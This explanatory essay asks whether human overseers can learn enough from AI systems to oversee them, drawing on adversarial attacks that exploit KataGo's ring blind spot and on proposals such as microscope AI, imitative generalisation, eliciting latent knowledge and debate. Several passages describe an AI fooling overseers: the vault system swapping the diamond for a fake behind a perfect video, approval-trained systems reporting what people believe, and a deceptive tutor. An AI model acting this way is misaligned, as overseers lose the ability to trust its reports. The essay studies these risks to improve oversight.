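### How a second program found KataGo's blind spot

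In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program to play against a fixed copy of KataGo. The program learned only from its own moves, because they wanted it to exploit KataGo, not imitate it. It could run KataGo's network on any position to predict KataGo's likely reply, but it had no access to the network's weights.

The first version won by getting KataGo to pass too early. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and KataGo passed while it was behind under the scoring rules for computer play. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5% after its last move but won only 1.2% of the time. Wang and colleagues then stopped KataGo from passing early and repeated the training, and the new version found a different weakness.

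Researchers measure KataGo's search in *visits*, the number of positions it examines before each move. It needs only about a hundred to play better than any human. With 4,096 visits per move, it lost 97.3% of 1,000 games to the new program. With ten million, which would take more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer, it still lost 72% of 50 games. Yet the new program plays Go badly enough to lose to amateurs.

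A Go player captures a group of connected stones by occupying every empty point next to it. These points are the group's *liberties*, and a group with plenty of them is usually safe. A group that encloses two separate empty spaces, called *eyes*, is permanently safe. The program won by luring KataGo into building a large group that closed into a ring around some of the program's stones, then surrounding the ring from outside and capturing it.

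Wu, KataGo's creator, thinks the network miscounts. In a forum post quoted by luigi in *Ars Technica article about go*, he compares its method to walking along a group in every direction, adding up liberties and eyes until the group ends. A large ring has no end, so the network keeps walking and counts the same points again. If a ring has three liberties and the network goes round four times, it counts twelve and treats a group in serious danger as safe. Wu says this method works on more than 99.9% of the data from natural games, so the network could do well in training without learning a harder one.

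Wu said in *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, a thread started by RobertJasiek, that this explanation is "definitely" not proven. But he had edited many positions one connection at a time, and the big misjudgement appeared when he closed a group into a ring, not when he only surrounded other stones. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar example from a different network. That network gave White a 79.9% chance of winning a ring position that Black should win. After the researchers swapped one stone to break the ring, the network correctly put White's chance at 1.7%.

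An overseer watching KataGo's estimated win rate would have had almost no warning. In the games it lost, KataGo typically put its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often dropped sharply only one move before the capture. Searching for longer sometimes helped. Wang and colleagues tested ten positions where KataGo had made a losing move with 1,600 search visits, and it found a winning move in eight of them with 500,000. But a billion visits were not enough in five positions from other games.

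### What an amateur learned from it

Kellin Pelrine, a strong American amateur and one of the researchers, studied records of the program's games and then used its strategy without computer help. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against a version of KataGo that was then the strongest program available on KGS, an online Go server, and also beat it after giving it head starts of three, five and nine stones. Shin Jin-seo, by contrast, needed a two-stone head start himself.

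The strategy also worked on Leela Zero, a separately trained program. Pelrine won six of nine games against it at 4,096 visits, according to *Human games*, the researchers' collection of game records. Pelrine would set up a small group for the program to surround, enclose the resulting ring, and make the capture certain before the program defended. This still took skill, because the capture had to be worth more than the territory Pelrine gave up elsewhere.

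Pelrine helped run the study, but other people have since beaten KataGo and several other programs in the same way. In the thread about Pelrine's games, a player called gennan mentions a report of a win by a 5 kyu player, an amateur far below professional strength. These players needed one piece of knowledge that KataGo lacked to find its mistake, and did not have to close the overall gap in strength.

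Players couldn't easily have learned about these weaknesses from KataGo. Enthusiasts and professionals had used the program for practice and analysis since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weaknesses before. A player who used KataGo to analyze a ring of stones would have seen a confident but wrong evaluation. Someone who already suspected a problem could have tested the evaluation by playing the position out, but nothing in KataGo's analysis would have raised that suspicion.

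Wu says people first found this problem with rings in about 2020 or 2021, before the second program exploited it, and he confirmed it in other Go programs at the time. The second program showed how to steer a whole game into such a position, which turned an obscure fault into a reliable way to win. It also produced many examples of the same mistake, so a person could work out what they had in common.

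That is a promising method for oversight. The grid engineer's company could train a second system to look for conditions in which the first system's schedule would black out the city. If most of the failures it found involved, say, a hot week with little wind, the engineer would know which schedules to check without having to understand everything else the scheduling system had learned.

It would also take a lot of computing power. Training the program that beat KataGo took about 14% as much as training KataGo itself. A Go player can see when an attack has worked, because the stones come off the board. It would be harder to check a supposed flaw in a power schedule, which might be a mistake by the second system.

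Pelrine's wins also don't show how well someone could oversee KataGo in ordinary use. Pelrine chose when to create a ring and knew what to look for. An overseer has to recognise the problem in positions she didn't create, perhaps after seeing thousands without a ring. She also has to accept KataGo's correct judgements. Wu notes that many large rings are safe by chance, so an overseer who rejected KataGo's judgement of every ring would often be wrong.

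### Has further training removed the blind spot?

Further training has made KataGo safe from the original attack, but researchers have kept finding new versions that work. In December 2022, Wu's project set 0.08% of KataGo's practice games to start from positions where someone was carrying out the ring attack. The project later added more such positions, some found by online players, and raised the share to a few tenths of a percent.

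Tseng and colleagues tested networks from this project and two defences of their own. In the first defence, an attacker and a defender trained against each other for nine rounds. The second replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which passes information between neighbouring points, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. Wu had suggested that the convolutional design might cause the blind spot.

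| Network under attack | Visits per move | Games won by the best ring attack |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The 27% comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the study by FAR.AI, the research institute that ran it. The researchers trained a different attacker against each network, so the rise to 56% doesn't mean that KataGo had become easier to beat. But the attacks all used roughly the same idea, with changes to the size of the ring or the stones inside it. Tseng and colleagues say that people find these differences subtle and have no more trouble defending against one version than another. The networks learned to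 defend against the versions they had met but still lost to new ones.

The rule "check any group that closes into a ring" covers all these versions, and a novice can follow it. A person may therefore learn more from a few examples of a flaw than the flawed system does. If so, an overseer's knowledge of a blind spot could stay useful after developers have trained the system on the known examples.

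People couldn't use every flaw the attackers found. One new attack, which did not involve rings, induced KataGo to give away two stones needlessly, then used a rule against repeating earlier board positions to stop KataGo from recapturing. The attacking program won 91% of games this way when KataGo used 512 visits per move. Pelrine could copy the attack when KataGo used one visit per move, but failed repeatedly at 256 and 512.

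Tseng and colleagues think the program can steer KataGo's search more precisely than a person can. To make this mistake, KataGo must search the area enough to choose the bad move, but not enough to find what follows. An overseer would only have to notice that KataGo was giving away two stones, which may be much easier than provoking the mistake.

Pelrine had more success with the ring attacks. One version took more than 20 attempts to work against the December 2023 network at 512 visits. A later version with a bigger ring worked on the third attempt at 4,096 visits.

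It is uncertain whether KataGo is still vulnerable, because the newest network in these tests dates from May 2024 and training could have improved later ones. *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Go Magic's written adaptation of a podcast interview, still lists circular groups among the things Go programs struggle with. Someone who copied the 2022 attack exactly would almost certainly lose today, but that is poor evidence that nobody could find a variant that works.

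Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is part of the cause. A program that always plays a copy of itself faces an equally strong opponent that evaluates positions the same way, so the two sides might not explore positions that both misjudge. An overseer who learns only from the system she oversees could have a similar problem.

### When people take over the machine's errors

People can also pick up a mistake from an AI system and keep making it without the system, which is called an *inherited error*. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023) reports three experiments with a simulated medical diagnosis task. Some participants received suggestions from an AI system that made systematic mistakes. The suggestions influenced their decisions, and they made the same kind of mistake when they later did the task without the system.

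A specialist may be harder to mislead than the participants, who could not bring years of experience to a simulated task. But even a specialist is in a similar position with machine-only knowledge, because by definition nobody has experience of it. The grid engineer can easily reject a claim that contradicts what she knows about cables, but she has much less knowledge to draw on when the claim is that the power flows follow a pattern no engineer has described.

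Repeated contact with a biased AI can also shift people's judgement. In experiments with 1,401 participants, *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2025) found that people who interacted with biased AI systems became more biased themselves, and that the effect was larger than when they interacted with other people. They often didn't realise how much the AI had influenced them, so an overseer in that position wouldn't know which of her judgements to recheck.

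Go programs have made mistakes that players could pick up from them. Early versions of KataGo misplayed the Flying Dagger, a notoriously difficult corner opening, until the project added positions from it to the training by hand. Tseng and colleagues left those positions out when they trained their vision transformer, and it seems to have developed a similar weakness. Ryan Li, a professional, used the opening to beat it. A player who had learned the opening from an early KataGo might have learned the mistake too, and would then have had little reason to question the program when it repeated the mistake.

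### How the total can hide the errors that matter

Learning from an AI can help an overseer catch more of its errors overall while making her worse at catching the ones she shares with it. In an invented example, the grid engineer's system makes 100 errors, 80 of them ordinary and 20 in its blind spot. Before it teaches her, she catches half of each kind, or 50 in total. Afterwards she catches 62 in total, but only 2 of the 20 in the blind spot, because she has learned to make the same mistakes as the system in those cases.

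| Kind of error | Number | Caught before teaching | Caught after teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80 | 40 | 60 |
| In the system's blind spot | 20 | 10 | 2 |
| All | 100 | 50 | 62 |

Her manager would see the number of errors she catches rise from 50 to 62. But she now misses 18 blind-spot errors instead of 10, and they make up nearly half of everything she misses. She misses 20 fewer ordinary errors and 8 more blind-spot errors, so the teaching does more harm than good if a blind-spot error does more than two and a half times as much damage as an ordinary one.

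Lessons that help an engineer catch this year's system's errors could make the engineer worse at catching a later system's errors. Suppose the developers fix three-quarters of the ordinary errors but none in the blind spot, leaving 20 of each. The untaught engineer would catch 20 of the 40, and the taught engineer only 17. Developers may well fix ordinary errors first, since those are easier to notice.

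The drop from a half to a tenth is only a guess. Real teaching might not change her ability to catch blind-spot errors, in which case she would catch 70 of the original 100. If a second system also taught her to recognise three-quarters of the errors in the first system's blind spot, as the attacking program did for Pelrine, she would catch 75.

Learning from the system should also help the engineer reject fewer good schedules, a benefit these totals leave out. Suppose she reviews 1,000 schedules, of which 900 are sound. If she used to reject a fifth of the sound ones because they looked strange, and now rejects a tenth, she makes 90 fewer unnecessary rejections. This matters when the AI is better than its overseer, as with AlphaGo's 37th move against Lee Sedol. But an overseer who approved everything would make no unnecessary rejections, so a test has to count both bad schedules approved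 and good ones rejected.

### How can an overseer tell teaching from persuasion?

An AI system has taught an overseer something if she can now make better judgements. If she only agrees with it more, it has merely persuaded her. She may not be able to tell which has happened, and the grandmasters' tests could not show it either, because a player who had accepted a false idea from AlphaZero would have gained as many points as one who had learned a true one.

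*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI systems persuaded people more effectively than debate champions did, and were almost three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. This doesn't show that AI systems can convince an engineer of something false about her own grid, but it does mean she shouldn't take a convincing explanation as evidence that it is true, especially if training rewarded the system for getting approval.

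A better sign is that the lesson works in cases the system did not choose or grade. If the system picked the examples, it could leave out the ones where the lesson fails, whether or not anyone intended that. The ring strategy won games against Leela Zero, a program that had played no part in training the attacking program, so Pelrine did not have to rely on the attacking program to know that the strategy worked. The engineer could use the lesson to predict which schedules from before the AI arrived caused overloads, then compare her predictions with the records.

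She could also change one detail at a time, as Wu did with his ring positions. Suppose the system's explanation is that two lines can be out in the same week because wind will cool the remaining ones. She can run the schedule through a grid simulator without the wind. If the remaining lines still don't overload, the schedule may be fine, but its safety doesn't depend on the wind. She should then be careful about applying the lesson to other lines.

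These checks help only if they don't share the system's errors. If the system was trained in the same simulator that is used to check it, both could be wrong about the same rare weather. Real outages are a more independent check, but she can't cause blackouts to test a lesson, and serious ones are rare. Long plans are even harder to check. A second AI system that argues against the first may help with these, though she then has to judge between the two.

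### What would a direct test look like?

The debugging questions in Shen and Tamkin's quiz came fairly close to testing error detection. But the assistant's job was to help programmers finish a task, not to teach them, and the quiz did not test whether they could find faults that the assistant itself tended to miss.

A direct test would need an AI system with known mistakes, including some in a blind spot that the participants haven't heard of. KataGo is well suited to this. Researchers could randomly assign amateur Go players to study with KataGo, to study games in which another program exploits it, or to practise without either. They could then show everyone the same positions with KataGo's estimated win rates and ask them which estimates are badly wrong.

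The positions should include some that KataGo misjudges in ordinary ways, ring positions that it gets wrong, and ring positions that it gets right. The correct answers could come from playing the positions out and having strong players check the results, rather than from KataGo. If studying with KataGo helped players find its ordinary mistakes but made them trust its judgement of rings, the results would look like those of the invented engineer.

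The test should also include at least one flaw that none of the lessons covered. Players who have studied ring attacks may become more suspicious of KataGo in general, or they may look only for rings and trust everything else. An overseer needs to know which happens, because the next serious mistake may be unrelated to the flaw she has learned to recognise.

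## How might AI teach its overseers, and what are the objections in principle?

Researchers have proposed four main ways for people to learn what an AI system knows. People could study the inside of its network, talk to it as they would to a tutor, learn new words for its ideas, or receive background notes that a search has found to improve their judgement. So far, researchers have tried these methods mostly on AI models and very little on people.

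The main objection in principle is that an AI system may learn from training faster than a person can learn from any form of teaching. This is a good reason not to depend on teaching alone, but teaching can still help because an overseer needs only part of what the system knows.

### Microscope AI

In the most radical proposal, called *microscope AI*, the AI system never makes a decision. Developers train a network to predict something, researchers examine its insides to find out what it has learned, and people act on that knowledge themselves. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (Hubinger, 2019) attributes the idea to Olah, who led a team at OpenAI at the time that studied how neural networks work. Olah discussed the post with Hubinger at length, but the interpretation is Hubinger's.

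Olah's example is Google Translate, which gives its user a translated sentence. A microscope would instead give her the network's knowledge of languages, and she would do the translating. Likewise, the grid engineer would learn about the pattern in the power flows and draw up the schedule herself rather than receive one. The concept vectors that Schut and colleagues extracted from AlphaZero are a small step in this direction.

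An engineer who uses a microscope doesn't have to check an AI's decisions, but she must do all the work herself. She must also check whether the network's knowledge is true, or she may adopt its errors. And she loses whatever part of the system's advantage came from computing power. Olah thought microscopes were unlikely to compete with systems that act. Hubinger reports that Olah put more hope in other uses of the same research, such as auditing a network for faults before anyone uses it.

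Olah believed that researchers could turn a neural network into code that people can understand, given enough effort. But the code might be as long as the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system, which has millions of lines. The engineer can't read that much by Friday, so somebody has to choose which parts she learns.

Olah also expected networks to become easier to understand as they improved, because weak ones rely on muddled versions of the concepts they need. He thought this trend would stop at around human level, after which the concepts would stay crisp but become increasingly alien. If he is right, the microscope will start to fail just as overseers begin to need it. Hubinger is more hopeful and suggests that people might still understand networks beyond that level with help from AI.

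### A model that teaches in conversation

An overseer could also ask the system directly. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) propose in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* that a language model should form a picture of what its user understands and teach accordingly, offering explanations without waiting for the right question and adjusting them over many turns. Meanwhile, the user forms her own picture of how the model works.

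One thought experiment involves a version of AlphaZero that can talk. If it found that a player understood sacrifices but struggled with slow manoeuvring, it could introduce a new concept in small steps, design puzzles for her weak points and answer her questions. In the real experiment, the grandmasters all got examples without explanations and couldn't ask questions, such as why Black's rook was badly placed.

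Kim and colleagues rely here on the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who argued that people learn best from tasks slightly beyond what they can do alone. The top grandmasters were probably as close to AlphaZero's ideas as any human. An engineer much further behind her system might need many intermediate lessons, and she would have to understand each one before starting the next.

Kim and colleagues describe hypothetical examples but did not test the method on learners. The school trial in Turkey is a reason for some caution, because students who got hints from GPT-4 did no better on the test than those who practised with a textbook. A tutor that tracks what each student understands might do better, but researchers still have to show this.

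They suggest testing a learner by having her predict the model's judgements. For example, after a conversation about what the model counts as a good answer, she would predict how it would judge new answers. This would show whether she has learned how the model judges, but not whether its judgements are right. An engineer could get full marks by predicting every schedule her system would approve, including the disastrous ones. A test for oversight should also require the learner to identify which judgements are wrong.

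Testing on people is slow and expensive, so Kim and colleagues would use language models as stand-in students while developing a method. This may help find bad lessons early. But a language model may already share many of the teacher's concepts, so a lesson that works on it may mean nothing to a person.

### New words for machine ideas

An AI and the people learning from it need words for what they are discussing. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that familiar words can mislead people about machines. If researchers find a part of a network that responds to positive reviews and call it the "sentiment neuron", they will tend to assume that it tracks what people mean by sentiment, whereas a new word would remind them that it might not.

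An obvious objection is that people can describe any new idea in the words they already have. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim accept that this may be possible, but point out that conversation would be awkward if we had to describe a house every time we mentioned one. They also reject the idea that the gap in understanding will close by itself as models improve. Models came to share more human concepts as they approached human ability, but a system that surpasses it will probably develop concepts that people lack.

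*Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025) tested a way to create such words. A language model represents each word as a list of numbers. The researchers added a new word to Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small Google model. Using 2,100 training examples, they adjusted only that word's numbers until asking for an answer described by the new word produced, for instance, a single sentence.

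On 100 new questions, the new words closed 92% of the gap between the model's normal behaviour and the training examples, averaged over seven concepts. The researchers then asked the model what each word meant. To check each description, they put it into the prompt in place of the word and measured whether the answers changed in the same way. The descriptions closed 83% of the gap on average, though only 32% for a word that meant "use the word 'like' a lot".

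Some of the model's explanations worked on models but would mislead a person. When the researchers asked for synonyms of the word for single-sentence answers, the model offered "lack". Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut its average response from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and Gemini-2.5-Flash, a different model, also gave much shorter answers. A person told that a schedule was a "lack schedule" would not know what to look for.

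So an explanation can pass a test on machines and still teach people nothing. Most of the concepts in the experiment were also human ones, such as flattery and brevity, so it is better evidence that people can teach words to models than that models can teach words to people. A later paper, *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (2025), goes further in the first direction by using new words to control models. A new word would give the engineer a useful label for a pattern in the power flows, but she would still have to learn the pattern.

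### Imitative generalisation

The last proposal is to search for the background knowledge that people are missing. Barnes (2021), in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*, starts from the view that overseers need to learn, or have access to, everything their models have learned. Otherwise a model could suggest plans that look good to overseers but have terrible consequences. The idea comes from Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who worked on it with Barnes at OpenAI.

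Suppose the engineer's company has records of past schedules and their results. A computer searches through possible sets of notes about how the grid works. For each set, it estimates how well people who accepted those notes would have predicted the results. It also considers how believable people find the notes, so that it doesn't pick an absurd theory that happens to fit. If z is a set of notes, x a past schedule and y its result, the search looks for the z that maximises:

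P(z) × P(y₁ | x₁, z) × P(y₂ | x₂, z) × … × P(yₙ | xₙ, z)

P(z) is the probability people assign to the notes being true. Each later term is the probability they would assign to the actual result if they accepted the notes.

For example, one set of notes might repeat the textbook, while another claims that wind in early August cools two of the lines. The engineer gives the textbook notes a probability of 1 in 10, but people using them would give the recorded results a probability of only 1 in 1,000. She gives the wind notes a probability of only 1 in 1,000, but people using them would give the recorded results 1 in 2. Multiplying the two probabilities gives the textbook notes a score of 1 in 10,000 and the wind notes 1 in 2,000, so the search ranks the wind notes higher.

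Nobody could read millions of sets of notes, so a model learns to imitate the predictions people would make with each set. Requiring notes that help people make predictions has an advantage over simply asking for an explanation. A system can give an appealing explanation unrelated to how it reaches its answers, but notes like that wouldn't help people predict anything.

This is still far from a working method. *Notes on Learning the Prior* says it would be an understatement to say that some details remained to be worked out. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) points out that the best notes might be too long for a person to absorb, in which case she would need AI assistants to use them. The notes also might not use her concepts. If they predict the readings of every meter on the grid without mentioning lines or cities, she may be unable to tell whether a city will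 lose power.

### Can training outrun understanding?

Christiano and colleagues also give the best-known argument that teaching might not be enough. They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. It predicts what a camera would show after each possible plan and carries out the plan whose video people like best. A plan too complicated for people to follow might replace the diamond with a fake, and the video would still look perfect.

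The system presumably has the information that the diamond will be gone, since it needs that to predict the video. Its developers could therefore train it to answer questions like "Is the diamond still there?", using cases where people know the answer. But this training might produce either a system that reports the information it has or one that predicts what a person watching the video would say, and the two would give the same answers except when a plan fools people.

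If people knew more, they could mark the answers correctly in harder cases, and the difference would show. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider having AI assistants run experiments, find arguments and explain the results to people. They think this plan could fail even if the assistants are honest and work as intended because, in their words, "gradient descent is more efficient than science".

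Gradient descent trains a neural network by repeatedly adjusting it to reduce its errors. "Science" here means any way in which people improve their understanding, including reading and argument. The text under the heading is much more cautious than the heading itself. They write that for any given kind of knowledge, "one or the other could be more efficient". They allow in a footnote that someone might yet show that groups of people could learn anything gradient descent can.

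In steps, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Gradient descent keeps whatever improves a system's predictions, whether or not anyone understands it.
2. People improve their understanding through changes that make sense to them.
3. Some knowledge may therefore be much cheaper to get by gradient descent.
4. Developers will add only a little to the cost of training a system in order to make its knowledge understandable.
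5. So people will never learn some of what the system knows.
6. The system could use that knowledge in a harmful plan that people would approve.

The description of gradient descent is hard to dispute, but the description of people is a little too narrow, since Go professionals improved by comparing their moves with a program's, often without any explanation. Even so, people need far more time per lesson than a network does.

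Christiano and colleagues use the example of AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, to show why the difference might be large. Training a model that can explain why a particular protein folds as it does might cost much more than training a better AlphaFold. This is plausible, but it rests on intuition rather than measurement.

On the other hand, learning something usually takes much less work than discovering it. The student networks in the AlphaZero study, for example, learned concepts from prototypes far faster than AlphaZero had through self-play. Christiano and colleagues themselves suggest that if aliens gave us the code for a simulation of our universe, we might understand it in a few years, even if it would have taken us tens of thousands to write. Even a few years may be too long, though, if developers replace the AI system every few months.

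The limit on spending is an economic assumption. Christiano and colleagues want a method that adds little to the cost of training because they worry that otherwise someone will deploy the cheaper, riskier system. A regulator could make every grid company pay twice as much for a schedule that engineers can check, but probably not a thousand times as much.

People may never learn some of what a system knows. How much this matters depends on how the system chooses its plans. Suppose it considers 1,000 schedules, and the engineer would give each a score out of 100. Of these, 990 are sound and would score at most 90. The other ten each have a hidden fault that makes them look cheaper, so they would score 95. A system that picks the schedule she would score highest will always pick a faulty one, although only 1% are faulty. Teaching her to recognise nine of the ten faults won't help, because the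 system will then pick the schedule with the tenth.

If the system instead picks schedules by how well they actually perform, as AlphaZero picks moves that help it win, nothing pushes its mistakes towards the things she doesn't know. Each fault she learns to recognise then makes her a better overseer. Partial teaching therefore helps much more when developers did not train the system to get her approval.

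Christiano and colleagues look for methods that work in the worst case, so they reject any method for which they can describe a single plausible failure. By that standard, their argument succeeds in showing that teaching can't guarantee good oversight of every possible system. It doesn't show how often teaching would fail in practice.

### How much does an overseer need to know?

Judging a plan often takes much less knowledge than making it. If the engineer could get an honest answer to "Will the city lose power?", she could reject a bad schedule without understanding how it goes wrong. Christiano and colleagues similarly say that people who learn the diamond is gone from the vault don't need to know how the thief took it.

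Pelrine's wins against KataGo are a real example. To find the program's mistake, Pelrine only needed to know that it misjudges groups that form a ring.

But someone had to find that fact first, and Christiano and colleagues don't know how to get an honest answer about the diamond. Judging a plan is easy when a bad one shows signs of failure or when a reliable test exists. It gets harder when the failure would come years later or depends on something the overseer has never heard of. For example, the vault system might exploit an effect in the camera's transistors that physicists haven't discovered, which common sense about diamonds wouldn't reveal.

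So Barnes asks for more than an overseer usually needs when she says people should have access to all of a model's knowledge. The engineer can ignore most of what her system has learned about saving money. But she needs to know how a schedule could cause a blackout, and she can't always tell in advance which of the system's knowledge is relevant to that.

This also answers much of the objection that AI does too much computation for people to check. If the system compared ten million schedules, the engineer can't confirm it chose the best, but she mainly needs to know that the one it chose is safe. Some safety checks also need a lot of computation. A grid with 500 lines has 124,750 pairs of lines that could fail together. An ordinary simulator can test them all, if she knows to ask for pairs and to include the lines already out for maintenance.

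### What if the system can't explain what it does?

People can often do things they can't explain. Kim and colleagues mention native speakers, who produce fluent sentences but struggle to teach the rules behind them. They argue that language models likewise can usually explain little about why they do well on one task and badly on another. A model may then give the engineer a sincere explanation that has little to do with how it produced the schedule.

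Recent results suggest that even strong models have serious trouble putting unfamiliar ideas into words. In 2026, Press and Golubev asked models to explain chess moves in words. Even with a library of tested rules, the best model did worse than random guessing. The models were explaining another program's moves, not their own, but an AI teaching knowledge that only machines have would need to explain equally unfamiliar ideas.

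Examples and corrections can partly replace words, as they did for the grandmasters and for the people who trained with Callaway and colleagues' tutor. Kim and colleagues also suggest that the person and the model could work out an explanation together. The person might ask what the model would do if the wind dropped, compare its answers across several cases and form a theory that neither had at the start.

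Skill learned from examples has its own drawbacks for oversight. The engineer may learn to sense reliably when a schedule is wrong but be unable to tell her manager why. She is also less likely to notice when a new schedule falls outside the cases she learned from.

### What if the teacher isn't honest?

An AI tutor could use what it learns about a student's beliefs to deceive her in ways she would fail to notice. Kim and colleagues accept that conversation may be the wrong method for a model that sets out to deceive people. For high-stakes uses, they suggest inspecting the network directly. In mid-2025 they wrote that most advanced models did not consistently show severe, overt deception, and they saw this as a good time for people to catch up.

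An AI teacher could also mislead people without intending to. If developers reward a system for answers that people mark as correct, and people sometimes mark wrong answers as correct, the system earns more reward by predicting people's opinions than by reporting the truth. Such a system would teach the engineer what she was already inclined to believe, so its lessons would seem unusually clear to her.

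Kim and colleagues suggest that researchers could change parts of a network while the model explains what is happening, much as surgeons talk to patients during brain surgery. A dishonest model would have to keep its story consistent with evidence the researchers can see. This is only a proposal, and it requires tools that can read the relevant parts of the network correctly. Hubinger notes that such tools may fail if a system is actively trying to deceive them.

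The engineer can at least test a lesson on cases that the system didn't choose, such as old outages. This protects her from false claims about things that have happened before, but much less from a system that teaches her accurately for years while leaving out one crucial fact.

### Should other AI systems help her judge instead?

The company could leave the engineer's knowledge as it is and give her AI assistants. In *debate*, two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a person decides which has made the better case. In *critique*, one system points out faults in another's work. Either way, she only has to recognise a problem when an assistant shows it to her.

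Saunders and colleagues found that model-written critiques helped people notice flaws in summaries that they would otherwise have missed. Christiano and colleagues describe the hope that AI systems could break harder questions into smaller and smaller parts, until a person can judge each one directly. The engineer might not be able to judge a whole schedule, but she could check whether a weather record shows wind on a certain day.

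In a debate, the judge may choose the more persuasive debater rather than the more truthful one. Hackenburg and colleagues found in 2026 that AI systems can out-persuade human debate champions. An equally persuasive opponent should help, but only if the truth is easier to defend than a falsehood. Christiano and colleagues also list "obfuscated arguments" among the known difficulties. A debater can present an argument with hundreds of steps, one of which is wrong, and the opponent may be unable to identify the wrong step.

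The latent-knowledge objection also applies to debate, which assists people instead of teaching them but still depends on their understanding. Christiano and colleagues conclude that debate would not solve their problem in the worst case, even if everything else about it worked. If neither debater can explain the transistor effect in terms that the judge understands, she will approve the plan.

The two also differ less than they first seem to. A good debate teaches the judge about one case, and she may remember some of it for the next. In an interview with Filan (2021), Barnes discussed how imitative generalisation could add to debate. Christiano and colleagues mention one way to combine them, in which the debaters propose whole models of the world and people test these against data.

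| Route | What the person must still do |
|---|---|
| Microscope AI | Understand what researchers find in the network, check it and make the decision herself |
| Teaching in conversation | Spend time learning, and test the lessons on independent cases |
| New words | Learn what each word refers to, and notice where it differs from a familiar idea |
| Imitative generalisation | Judge whether the notes are believable, then apply them |
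| Debate or critique | Follow the decisive point and resist a persuasive but false one |

The great practical advantage of assistance is that it can improve as fast as the systems it checks. A new critic can be ready on the same day as a new scheduling system, while the engineer may need months to learn how that system works. But a critic built from the same model as the system may share the system's blind spots, so developers might have to train the critic specifically to find faults, as researchers did with the program that beat KataGo.

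The engineer would probably do best with both. Suppose one assistant says that wind will keep the remaining lines cool, and another replies that the hottest days are often calm. She needn't have thought of either point herself, but she does need to know that average wind speed can't settle the matter and that she should ask for the records of hot, calm days. If her assistants always ask for those records first, she will get little practice at choosing what to ask, so she should sometimes write down her own questions before she reads theirs.

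## Can human learning keep pace with AI progress?

People probably can't learn everything that fast-improving AI systems know, but they may not need to when a reliable test does most of the checking. In November 2026, computers confirmed an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics, within about a day. Nearly a week later, mathematicians still had no complete, readable explanation of the proof.

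### A simple model of the gap

If an overseer and an AI system both improve at a steady rate, the capability gap after t years is:

gap = starting gap + (AI's yearly gain − person's yearly gain) × t

The AI's progress matters here only to the extent that it adds to what the engineer at the grid company must know to judge the system's work. Suppose she starts 10 units short of that knowledge and learns 3 units a year. The table shows her gap with a system that never changes, one that adds 5 units a year, and one that adds 1 unit in the first year and doubles that amount each year after.

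| Year | What she has learned | Gap, frozen system | Gap, steady improvement | Gap, accelerating improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 3 | 7 | 12 | 8 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 14 | 7 |
| 3 | 9 | 1 | 16 | 8 |
| 4 | 12 | 0 | 18 | 13 |

She learns the same amount in every case. She catches up with the frozen system during the fourth year but falls further behind the steadily improving one. The last column is the easiest to misread, because the gap shrinks for two years and a company that stopped measuring then would think she was catching up.

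Some of her knowledge will also go out of date. If a third of what she learns applies only to the current version, and the developers replace that version every year, she keeps only 2 of the 3 units she gains each year.

Nobody can fill in these numbers for a real power grid. In Go, handicap stones measure the gap between a player and a program, but other fields have no such unit. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, rates them by the length of the tasks they can complete, based on how long a skilled person would take. The research group Epoch AI combines many test results into a single Capabilities Index. Neither measure shows how much more an overseer has to know. A system that moves from one-hour tasks to two-hour tasks may only be using familiar ideas for longer, or it may have found an idea the engineer has never heard of.

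### How fast has AI moved in mathematics?

Human learning and AI progress have no common unit of measurement, but we can compare when each happened. Professional Go players improved over several years while studying programs that may have had little room left to improve.

Mathematicians have had much less time. In May 2026, *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov et al., 2026) reported that its best AI agent had solved 9 of 353 open problems posed by Paul Erdős. The same month, an OpenAI model solved a better-known Erdős problem, about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for moving fluids and carries a $1 million prize. It released hundreds more results in October, and the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis followed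 in November.

The point-distance result and the Riemann proof came six months apart, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. Mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the hypothesis might come in 2050. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of predictions, had given a 10% chance that another problem from the same prize list would be solved by the end of the year. An employer deciding what overseers will need to know in two years has to rely on similar forecasts.

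These dates track the systems' output, which may grow much faster than the amount a person has to learn to understand it. If fifty proofs use the same new technique, a mathematician who understands that technique has a good start on understanding all fifty.

### What happened to OpenAI's 722 manuscripts?

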